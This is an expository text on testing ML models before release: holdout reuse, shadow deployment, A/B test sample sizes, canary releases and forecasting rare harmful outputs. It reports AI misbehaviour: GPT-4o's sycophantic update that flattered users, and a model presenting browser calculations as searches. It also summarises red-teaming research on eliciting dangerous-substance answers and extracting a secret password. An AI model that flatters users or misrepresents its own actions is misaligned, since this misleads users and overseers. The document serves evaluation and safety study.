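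Another mode of ease.ml/ci suits a promotion gate particularly well. Developers see every result until the first candidate passes, and then the team must supply a new test set. Until then every result has been a failure, so there is only one possible candidate at each step instead of a growing tree of possible candidates. The requirement for 1,000 attempts therefore drops to 81,000 labels, the same as when results are hidden. However, the team needs 81,000 new labels after each promotion.

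An issuer can refill its test set with newly confirmed frauds, but how quickly these arrive depends on the fraudsters and the dispute process, so producing candidates faster doesn't speed up the refill.

### Partial tests with full audits

Evaluation can also take a lot of computing. Aggarwal and colleagues estimate that running GPT-5.4 on a single long benchmark costs about $4,000. In *TIMEGATE*, Chakraborty, Das and colleagues (2026) propose testing most candidates on a random subset of the validation set and running the full test only occasionally.

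In the main example, the team first runs both the full test and a 10% slice of it for ten cycles to see how often they lead to the same decision. If they agree often enough, the team switches to the slice. It still runs the full test every tenth cycle as an audit, and whenever a candidate's score on the slice falls within two points of the pass mark. Over a simulated 100 cycles, this used 34 units of computing, compared with 100 for running the full test every time. The first ten cycles used 11 units, the slices in the other 90 used 9, nine audits used 9, and five close calls used 5.

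The simulation recorded no wrong promotions, but Chakraborty and colleagues say this follows from how they built the pool of candidates. They drew the simulated cycles from 36 training runs of one language model on one task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, with a pass mark of 80% accuracy. The partial and full tests had already agreed on 35 of the 36 runs. When the researchers raised the pass mark to 95%, which more candidates scored close to, agreement on 10% slices fell to 81%.

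The two-point margin also looks too narrow for slices of this size. The validation set had 872 reviews, so a 10% slice has about 87, and a score near 80% on 87 reviews has a standard deviation of more than four points. A candidate with a true accuracy of 78%, which should fail, would score above 82% about one time in six and pass without a full test. A pipeline that tested hundreds of such candidates would promote dozens of them. The issuer could widen the margin or use larger slices, but either change would reduce the savings.

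Testing candidates on only part of the test set does not reduce adaptive reuse. A fixed slice with a tenth of the cases has a margin of error about three times as wide as the full set's, so the team can use it for fewer decisions before having to replace it.

Chakraborty and colleagues did not test what happens when the data change. If a new kind of fraud made the slice misleading just after an audit, the issuer might not find out for ten cycles. They suggest more frequent audits where such shifts are likely. An audit every fifth cycle would cut the saving in their simulation from 66% to 57%.

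## When does beating the current model justify replacing it?

A holdout set shows how well a candidate performs on stored cases. Before replacing the current model, a team also needs to know whether the candidate does better on today's requests, with real users responding to the answers. The team can run both models side by side and let only one of them act, or it can split users at random and give each group a different model. A candidate can win either comparison by chance, or win while causing harm that the test didn't measure, so a win alone doesn't justify replacing the current model.

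### Two models, one decision

In shadow deployment, both models receive identical requests, so any difference in output must come from the models or the software that runs them. The team can ignore requests on which the two models agree.

Suppose the card issuer runs its new fraud detector in shadow mode on 100,000 payments, and the models disagree about 400. The candidate would have held 250 payments that the current model let through, and let through 150 that the current model held. The issuer can classify most of the 250 within weeks, because customers dispute fraudulent payments. If 60 turn out to be fraud, the candidate would have stopped 60 frauds that the current model missed and delayed 190 honest customers. The issuer can then decide whether stopping those frauds justifies the delays.

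The candidate should run on the software that will serve it after release. Wu and Xu generated text with one program at reduced precision, then used another at full precision to recalculate the probability of each token. Both programs used the same weights, but their probabilities differed by more than 5% for 11.5% of the tokens. Wu and Xu propose a written contract that limits such differences for each type of request and specifies the response to a breach. Depending on the breach's severity, the system would log it, freeze the promotion or return to the reference software.

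### What a shadow model never finds out

Customers never see a shadow model's predictions, so a shadow test can measure how accurate the predictions are but not how customers react to them. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) describes an "uncanny valley" effect at the travel agency Booking.com, where very accurate predictions can unsettle customers.

Conversations cause a different problem. Suppose the current chatbot asks a customer for an order number, while the candidate would have asked what was wrong with the order. The customer types the number, and from then on the candidate is continuing a conversation it would not have started. Reviewers can judge each of its replies separately, but they can't tell whether it would have solved the customer's problem sooner.

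Models that take actions are even harder to shadow. If a candidate could issue refunds, some customers would get two, so engineers have to block its actions or send them to a mock system. The mock system returns made-up responses, which affect everything the candidate does next. Even a fraud detector influences later events, because a thief whose payment fails may try another card.

In lending, the current model's decisions also determine which outcomes the lender can observe. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans and the current model approves 6,000. The candidate would approve 5,400 of those people, reject the other 600, and approve 600 applicants whom the current model rejected. The lender will eventually learn how many of the first 600 defaulted, say 60, but not how many of the second 600 would have, because they received no loans. The candidate is better if that number is 30 and much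 worse if it is 120, but the lender can't tell which from the shadow data, however long it waits.

The lender could find out by approving some of the rejected applicants at random. This costs money, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 12 of 60 such borrowers defaulted, the true default rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

### How many users does an A/B test need?

An A/B test avoids most of these blind spots because the candidate model serves some of the users. Each customer talks to one chatbot from start to finish, and the lender sees which of the loans the candidate approved end in default. The test needs a large number of users.

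Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a simple rule for two groups of equal size:

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of users in each group, σ² is the variance of the metric, and δ is the smallest change the team wants to detect. The rule assumes a two-sided 5% test, which produces a false alarm 5% of the time when the models are equal. Half of those false alarms favour the candidate. The rule also assumes 80% *power*, which is an 80% chance of detecting a true change of size δ.

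The 16 comes from these two choices. The difference between the groups has a standard error of σ√(2/n), and a result counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to reach significance 80% of the time, the true effect δ must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², and Kohavi and colleagues round the 15.7 up to 16.

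Suppose 5% of a travel site's visitors make a booking, and the team wants to detect a change of 0.1 percentage points. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), here 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The effect squared is 0.001² = 0.000001. The test therefore requires 16 × 0.0475 / 0.000001 = 760,000 users per group, or 1.52 million in total. Detecting a change of one percentage point would require only 7,600 users per group.

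With 100,000 new visitors a day, the test for 0.1 points would take just over 15 days. Experiments on Booking.com's search ranking typically ran for two to four weeks (InfoQ, 2026). One visitor can take part in several tests of unrelated features, which helps explain how the larger companies can start over 100 treatments every business day. But two rival ranking models can't both order the same page of results, and testing 200 of them separately would take about 304 million visitors.

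Many champion-challenger tests give the challenger a smaller share of traffic to limit the damage if it performs badly. The smaller group's result is noisier, so the comparison takes longer. With a 10% share, the same test would need about 4.2 million users in total instead of 1.52 million.

Kohavi and colleagues analyse a published test that did not meet these requirements. It compared two versions of a web page. On the old page, 3 of 82 visitors completed the desired action, against 12 of 75 on the new one. The publisher announced a 337% improvement and called the result highly significant. Detecting a 10% improvement would have taken about 41,600 visitors per page. With around 80, the test had only 3% power to detect an improvement that small. At such low power, a significant result is nearly as likely to point in the wrong direction as the right one.

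### Getting more from the same traffic

A candidate model can change the outcome only for users to whom it gives a different answer than the current model. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a set of slides explaining the Booking.com paper, gives an example in which the current model is right 80% of the time. The candidate corrects half of its errors but makes new ones in 5% of cases, so the results differ for only about 15% of users, and the other 85% add noise to the test.

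Booking.com therefore compares only users for whom the models disagree. In this example, that would cut the traffic needed from 1.52 million to about 228,000, if the affected users' behavior varies about as much as everyone else's. To identify those users, the site has to run both models on every request and show only one model's answer, which amounts to a shadow comparison inside an A/B test.

*Learning to Match* (2018), another paper on Booking.com's models, points out a limit of this method. As models improve, they disagree less often, until the effect of a further improvement becomes very hard to detect. The team behind a mature product can keep building slightly better models when no practical test can confirm the improvement.

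Teams can also compare ranking models by *interleaving*, which merges the results of two models into one list and counts which model's items people buy. Each user sees items from both models, so differences between users matter less. *How well do offline metrics predict online performance of product ranking models* reports 114 such comparisons by Amazon researchers, over billions of searches. Interleaving shows which model's items shoppers prefer, but not whether they would spend more in total, and it can't be used for a yes-or-no decision such as a fraud hold.

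### Choosing what to count

Before the test starts, the team picks a *success metric*, the number the candidate is supposed to improve. For the fraud detector, this might be the share of payments that turn out to be undetected fraud. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and the current model catches 70% of fraud, the share is 3 in 10,000. A candidate that caught 80% would lower it to 2 in 10,000, and a test would need about 480,000 payments per group to detect the drop.

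A detector that held every payment would easily beat the current model on that test. *Guardrail metrics* are numbers that must not get worse while the success metric improves, such as the share of honest customers whose payments the bank delays. Response time is another common guardrail. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its site, Bernardi and colleagues found that about 30% more delay reduced the share of visitors who booked by about 0.5%, so a more accurate but slower model could lose more bookings than it gains.

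Passing a guardrail is weak evidence that a candidate is harmless if the test was too small. A test with 80% power to detect a 0.1-point rise in complaints would detect a rise half that size only about 29% of the time. A team that wants to rule out harm needs a *non-inferiority test*, which passes the candidate only if the data exclude a loss bigger than a stated margin. Adding guardrails also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent guardrails, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm about harm, a harmless candidate would trip at least one about 40% of the time.

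Some effects change after the test ends. A *novelty effect* is a temporary response to the change itself. Visitors may click on a rearranged page because it is unfamiliar, then return to their old habits a month later. People may also dislike a new design until they have learnt it. Engineers can look for both patterns by plotting the effect against the number of days since each user first encountered the candidate, or by keeping a small group on the old model for several months after release. A fraud team's gains are also likely to shrink as thieves learn what the new model catches.

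The calculation also assumes that the model serving one user has no effect on another user's outcome. Statisticians call such an effect *interference*. Suppose a city has 100 hotel rooms left for a busy weekend. Visitors served by the candidate model book 60 of them, and visitors served by the current model book the other 40. The test shows a 50% advantage for the candidate, but after full release the site would still sell 100 rooms. Fraud tests can mislead in the same way if thieves move from well-protected cards to the others.

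The usual remedy is to assign each city or day to one model, so that people who compete for the same rooms get the same treatment. This leaves far fewer independent units. With assignment by city, a test with three million visitors in 40 cities has, in some respects, a sample size of 40.

### Do better offline scores bring better results?

Teams would waste less live traffic on weak candidates if offline scores reliably identified the ones worth testing. Bernardi and colleagues checked whether they do at Booking.com. They paired models that had already proved their value in a live trial with proposed successors. For each pair, they plotted the change in offline accuracy against the change in a business metric, such as the share of visitors who booked.

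Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1 between the two. It mentions 46 comparisons, but the passage reproduced in Motohashi's slides refers to 46 models, which make 23 pairs. With 23 pairs, a 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.26, so the study rules out a strong positive relationship at Booking.com but not a weak one. A relationship is also harder to detect because most of the successors had already improved on the offline metric, which narrows the range of the data.

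Bernardi and colleagues suggest several explanations besides the uncanny valley. A product may have no value left to gain, or the two models may agree too often for the test to detect a difference. The offline metric may also be a poor substitute for the business goal. For example, one model learnt to recommend hotels very similar to the one on the screen. People clicked on them, presumably to compare, and then booked less often because they had too many similar options.

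*Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) reviewed earlier comparisons of offline and live results, and in most of them the model that was most accurate offline did not do best with users. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Online-offline discrepancy*, Pinterest's advertising team reported in February 2026 that new models had cut one measure of prediction error by 20–45%. But in live tests, advertisers' cost per sale or other action stayed the same or got slightly worse in important segments.

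Other teams find offline scores more useful. *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023) treats an offline gain of just 0.3% as a promising sign that a live test will show more bookings. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) found that, within one advertising system, offline scores generally tracked revenue more closely at the pre-ranking stage than at the matching stage, where several methods propose advertisements in parallel.

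The difference is probably due to how directly the model determines the result. *Learning to Match* calls a model "loosely coupled" if a reasonably good version already provides most of a feature's value, so only big improvements in accuracy have a visible effect. Airbnb's search model controls what each guest sees first, so a small improvement can affect bookings. A team can plot its past offline gains against its past A/B results, as Booking.com did, to measure how the two are related in its own product.

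### How many wins are false?

Even a well-run A/B test produces false winners. As with a holdout test, they make up a larger share of all winners when fewer of the candidates are good. Suppose a team tests 1,000 candidates and 100 are truly better than the current model. At 80% power, 80 of these win. Of the 900 that are no better, 2.5%, or about 22, win by luck, so about 22% of the roughly 102 winners are false.

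If only 10 of the 1,000 candidates are better than the current model, 8 of those 10 win the comparison. About 25 of the other 990 also win by chance, so 76% of the wins are false.

Kohavi and colleagues calculated the share of wins that are false from success rates that companies have published. The table adds a hypothetical automated search in which one candidate in a hundred is better.

| Where | Truly better | False wins at 80% power | False wins at 20% power |
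|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% | 20% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% | 42% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22% | 53% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% | 59% |
| Automated search | 1% | 76% | 93% |

These figures assume that every other candidate is exactly as good as the current model. Worse candidates win less often, so a pipeline that produced mostly bad ones would have fewer false wins. But teams get more false wins if they try several versions of an idea, or if they check the results every day and stop at the first good one.

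When one candidate in a hundred is better, the team could reduce false wins to 5% of all wins by tightening the threshold from 5% to about 0.085%, but each test would then need about 2.2 times as many users to keep the same power. Retesting only the winners takes much less traffic. Of the 33 winners in the example, about 6 of the 8 good ones and fewer than 1 of the 25 lucky ones would pass a second test with new users. This would lower the share of false wins to about 9% and add only about 3% to the total traffic.

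The first round would still use 1.52 billion users, so a fast pipeline has to discard most candidates offline. A screen that passed 87% of good candidates and 11% of bad ones would leave about 118 of the 1,000, of which 7% would actually be better than the current model. But this works only if offline results predict live ones. If the correlation between them were near zero, as at Booking.com, the screen would reduce the test traffic without raising the share of better candidates.

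False wins matter more for models than for website buttons. *In defense of false positives (why you can't fail with A/B tests)* (2014) argues that they matter little when the goal is to improve user metrics, unlike in drug trials, where approving a useless treatment does great harm. The argument is sound for buttons, because a website loses almost nothing by adopting a new one that works no better than the old one. But a new fraud detector with the same average performance makes its mistakes on different customers, and may have faults that none of the metrics cover. If three in four replacements bring no benefit, the issuer usually takes that risk without gaining anything.

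### A weak champion

Beating the current model is weak evidence of a new model's quality if the current model has degraded. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) describes how Booking.com compared production systems with simple, cheap baselines in non-inferiority tests. Most of the baselines were no worse than the production systems, within the margin the tests allowed. The production systems had beaten baselines when they were first released, so their performance had degraded since.

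A challenger could beat the current model and still be no better than a simple rule. A team can check for this by testing the rule on a small third group of users. If the rule does as well as the challenger, the team can save the cost of running a complicated model. The team can also retrain the current model on recent data before the test, to separate the benefit of a new design from that of newer data.

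An old system can also be hard to beat. Booking.com's 2005 ranking formula combined bookings and page views with a random number. InfoQ reports that when the company tried to replace it with machine learning, the formula proved "undefeatable" because of limits in its infrastructure. When a new model fails to beat the current one, the infrastructure may be as much the cause as the model itself.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

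In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that had passed most of its tests, then withdrew the new version within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each update, its engineers tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined the promising ones into a single candidate. Training rewards the model for answers that score well on a mixture of signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. This time, one change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

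The candidate then went through automated evaluations of chat performance, personality, and skills such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users received the candidate in an A/B test that tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

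OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company decided to release the model based on the favourable numbers, despite the testers' unease.

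The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began returning all traffic to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

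A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because adding users reduces the role of luck but doesn't correct a flawed metric. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counted thumbs-up ratings as evidence that it was better. A model that had learnt to please people would therefore do well on that test. In its first statement, the company also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which can't measure how people feel about a flattering assistant after months of use.

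Testing the changes one at a time did not reveal the problem either. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A guardrail metric for sycophancy on the combined model could have revealed this even in a shadow comparison, since reviewers could have compared the two versions' answers to the same messages.

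The software developer Simon Willison, in his comment *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, try some models on volunteers first, and list known limitations in the release notes for small updates.

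The new rule would have stopped this release, but that doesn't show how well it works in general. OpenAI does not say how many earlier updates turned out fine after testers disliked them. If testers find something slightly off in most candidates, a rule that lets them block a release will stop many good ones. OpenAI published both statements within a week of starting the rollback, so they contain commitments but no results. Measuring the rule's effect would require recording every tester's objection and what happened afterwards, and running limited trials of some models that testers wanted to block. At five major updates a year, three years of records would cover only about 15 releases.

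## Can a canary release catch rare, severe failures?

A short canary release will probably end before a failure that affects one request in a million first occurs, and the team will then release the candidate to everyone. A canary is better at catching common failures, and will reveal one that affects one request in a hundred within minutes.

### What a clean canary proves

Suppose a candidate has handled n requests without a failure. Its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero, and the team wants to know how far above. If requests fail independently, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

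(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication in a procedure. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate much above 3%, but not one of 2%.

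To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, a team needs about 3 million requests without a failure. If a service gets 10 million requests a day, a 1% canary receives 100,000 of them, so this would take 30 days. The table gives the chance that at least one failure occurs in such a canary.

| Failure rate | Failures a day after full release | Canary of one hour | Canary of one day | Canary of 30 days |
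|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 34% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 4% | 63% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 0.4% | 10% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 0.04% | 1% | 26% |

Having more users doesn't reduce the number of daily failures that a clean canary could miss. After one clean day at 1% of traffic, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000 requests, or 300 failures a day at full release. A service with ten times the traffic would have a bound ten times lower, which still allows 300 failures a day. Only a larger share of traffic or a longer canary lowers that number. Three clean days at 10% would lower it to 10.

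Long canaries also limit how many candidates a team can release. If each candidate needed 1% of traffic for 30 days, the service could run at most 100 canaries at once, or start about three a day, and the current model would get no traffic. A team that releases often therefore tends to use short canaries, which faulty candidates can pass by luck. A candidate that fails on average once in 100,000 requests has a 37% chance of getting through a one-day canary of 100,000 requests without failing. If an automated system submits three versions of this candidate, with small edits that don't fix the fault, there is a 75% chance that at least one passes.

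The rule of three doesn't account for how severe a failure is. In a 30-day canary, a candidate with a one-in-a-million failure rate would fail three times on average, and each failure would affect a real person. Three failures may be acceptable if each wrongly blocks a payment, but not if each could kill someone.

### Missed failures and repeat customers

A clean record may only mean that nobody noticed the failures. When a study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

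If a detector catches a share s of all failures, a canary release with no detected failures in n requests only shows that the failure rate is below about 3/(s × n). With a detector that catches one failure in five, ruling out a one-in-a-million rate would take 15 million requests, or 150 days at 100,000 requests a day. The team can estimate s by planting known failures and measuring the share that the detector catches.

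Detectors also raise false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 good requests would flag about 3,000 of the 3 million requests in the 30-day canary. Reviewers would have to search those for perhaps three real failures.

The rule of three also assumes that requests are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the 3 million requests come from 30,000 customers who send 100 each. If a fault depends entirely on the customer, for instance on an unusual character in their name, the team has tested only 30,000 independent cases, so the upper bound rises from one in a million to one in 10,000.

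*Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* deals with the same problem, because many children in the trials had received several treatments. No child was harmed, so the data could not show how strongly harms would cluster in the same child. The paper therefore calculates the bound for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. In the canary example, a correlation of 0.5 would give a bound of about one in 20,000.

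Many current models already fail occasionally, so a team may need to find out whether a candidate fails more often. Suppose the current model fails once in 100,000 requests and the candidate twice. For rare failures the variance is about equal to the failure rate, here 1.5 in 100,000 on average. The A/B sample-size formula, with its constant at 15.7 before rounding, gives

n = 15.7 × 0.000015 / 0.00001² ≈ 2.35 million requests per version

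At 100,000 requests a day for each version, this takes more than three weeks, during which the current model would fail about 24 times and the candidate about 47 times. If the team compared the canary with all the remaining traffic, it would know the old failure rate almost exactly, and the canary would need only about 1.2 million requests.

### Checking a canary every second

These calculations assume that the team chooses a sample size and checks the result once. But engineers want to stop a broken candidate as soon as possible, so they keep checking. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the result is checked once. The measured difference between two identical versions rises and falls by chance as data arrive, and someone who tests after every request will stop the first time it crosses the threshold.

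In a Netflix study, *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated how repeated testing causes false alarms. They compared two streams of random numbers drawn from the same distribution, testing after every new pair until each stream had 5,000 observations, and ran this simulation 100 times. Two ordinary statistical tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 simulations. Netflix's existing canary system used the second test, and developers there often ran it repeatedly during a canary.

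The researchers' replacement was a *sequential test*, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the team checks the results. It raised no false alarms in the simulations. Netflix's test uses the whole distribution of a measurement. For example, it calculates the share of videos that start within one second of a viewer pressing play, within two seconds, and so on for every possible delay. These shares form a curve for each version, and the test draws a band around each curve, wide enough that the true curve will probably stay inside it for the entire test.

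The bands narrow as data arrive. If they separate at any point, the test reports a difference. The developer can also choose a tolerance, and the candidate passes once the bands show that any remaining difference is smaller than the tolerance.

This flexibility requires more data. With a false-alarm limit of 1% and 10,000 observations per version, each band extends 3.0 percentage points above and below its curve. In a test designed for a single look, the bands would extend only 1.7 points. The sequential test needs about three times as many observations to match that width.

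Comparing whole distributions can reveal faults that an average hides. A candidate might start most videos slightly faster but make people on slow connections wait much longer, leaving the average unchanged. Lindon and colleagues argue that those longer waits matter more, because the people affected already have poor service and are more likely to cancel.

In one Netflix canary, the test took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. The median delay had risen by 11 to 255 milliseconds, and the 75th percentile by 51 to 635 milliseconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. The test detected this in 11.08 seconds from the longer gaps between successful starts. Netflix's previous method would have taken at least 30 minutes in both cases. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their method, so the cases don't show how often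 it misses a fault.

Canaries catch this kind of failure well because it affects many requests, takes effect at once and leaves an automatic record. Crashes, timeouts, missing inputs and a sudden jump in the share of payments held are similar. For the card issuer, a canary is therefore a good defence against a fraud detector that starts freezing large numbers of cards.

Netflix's test is much worse at detecting rare failures. If a bug made one video in 1,000 extremely slow to start, the two curves would differ by only 0.1 percentage points. The researchers' formula implies that the bands would separate only after about 38 million starts per version. Counting errors and comparing the gaps between them works better, but detecting a doubled error rate would still take about 400 errors from the old version and 800 from the new. At error rates of one and two in 100,000, that means about 40 million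 requests per version.

Lindon and colleagues acknowledge that tests take longer for rarely used devices, and that viewing habits may change before such a test ends. They suggest instead comparing each version's share of all events, because this comparison stays valid even if the total rises and falls during the day.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

Developers of language models can get some warning of a rare failure. The same query can produce a different answer each time, so a model that refuses a query once may comply on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They developed a method at Anthropic that uses the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment.

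Suppose a team tests 1,000 queries. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and the worst of the 1,000 has a probability of 10^−2. The exponent halves as the number of queries grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. If that pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10^−1, and the worst of 100,000 will have 10^−0.5, or about one in three. The team would expect a serious failure in deployment even though no test query had produced one more than 1% of the time.

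To apply this to real data, the researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line once the scores are high enough. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

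They tested the method on automatically generated queries that asked how to make one of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For most tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate without generating thousands of answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That share was 72% across all the test and deployment sizes they tried.

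The method's average error across all sizes was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. It underestimated the worst query's risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For a promotion gate, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make an unsafe candidate look safe.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers generated many answers to each query and checked them for useful instructions. In some cases, no test query had succeeded more than half the time, but one of the later queries did. The forecast predicted this in 75% of those cases.

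The total risk can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of 10 million daily queries had a one-in-10-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the service would produce one a day on average.

The method assumes that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small beta test, but note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and users may find new uses for it. They checked forecasts only up to about 100,000 distinct queries, because generating the billions that a large deployment receives would have cost too much.

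### What later tests of forecasting found

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user messages labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 messages to forecast the worst case among 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

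A small test can miss a rare kind of query. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts contained text specially optimised to extract it. A test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. The ordinary prompts gave little information about how the model would respond to an attack, so a better method of extrapolating from them could not have fixed the forecast.

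Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the forecast line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal the password. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

Without a safeguard, however, this training can make forecasts more accurate by making the model worse. In one run, the highest chance of revealing the password rose from 11% to over 50%. The researchers therefore recommend checking a trained model with measurements not used in its training.

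Elicitation probabilities are also hard to measure, since measuring a one-in-10,000 answer by simple repetition may take tens of thousands of attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number of attempts by sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. The copy produces harmful answers more often, so the researchers correct for this by weighting each answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the method that generated it. This matched the results of simple repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The technique requires access to the model's parameters, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not.

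Their results also show that checking one answer per query can miss many queries that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous queries when the researchers took its single most likely response. After 10,000 attempts per query, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Rewording a query could also greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. For one query about spreading xenophobia, that chance was about one in a million with Microsoft's Phi-4, but it was 19% for the most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings. A forecast based on only one wording of each query could therefore miss much of the risk.

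*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which needs only the ability to send prompts and read the answers. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme answers, and searches for similar prompts that produce even more extreme ones. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often models produced extremely long answers. They warn against reading the results as rates in real use because their prompts are artificial. A team could still use the same prompts to compare a candidate with the current model.

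### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tests a candidate model by replaying recent conversations instead of using artificial queries. Its system removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a user's message and has the candidate write the next reply. An automated grader checks the reply for misbehaviour. As in shadow deployment, users never see these replies.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested replay on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency later changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, its estimates of the actual rates were no better overall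 than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and live software, especially in how tools worked. Engineers may be able to fix many of these differences, but until they do, a low predicted rate is weak evidence that a behaviour will be rare.

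OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that simulating deployment can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur almost 5,000 times daily. OpenAI therefore still runs targeted tests and has people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. These can find a severe failure without waiting for an ordinary user to trigger it, but they don't show how often it will happen.

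### Failures that more traffic won't reveal

A canary release misses failures whose harm appears only after it ends, however many requests it handles. For example, customers dispute fraudulent payments weeks after they occur, so a two-day canary of a fraud detector that misses a new type of theft would show no problem. The card issuer could monitor the canary customers for two months before releasing the model to others, but that would also delay every good model.

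Coordinated misuse is also hard to detect in a small random sample. If a criminal group spreads an attack over 200 accounts, a 1% canary will contain about two of them, and their activity may look normal without the other 198. The canary may also contain no attackers. If ten groups each use one account, there is a 90% chance that none of them receives the candidate. After full release, a group that finds a weakness can exploit it thousands of times in an hour, so a failure rate of zero during the canary is weak evidence that failures will stay rare.

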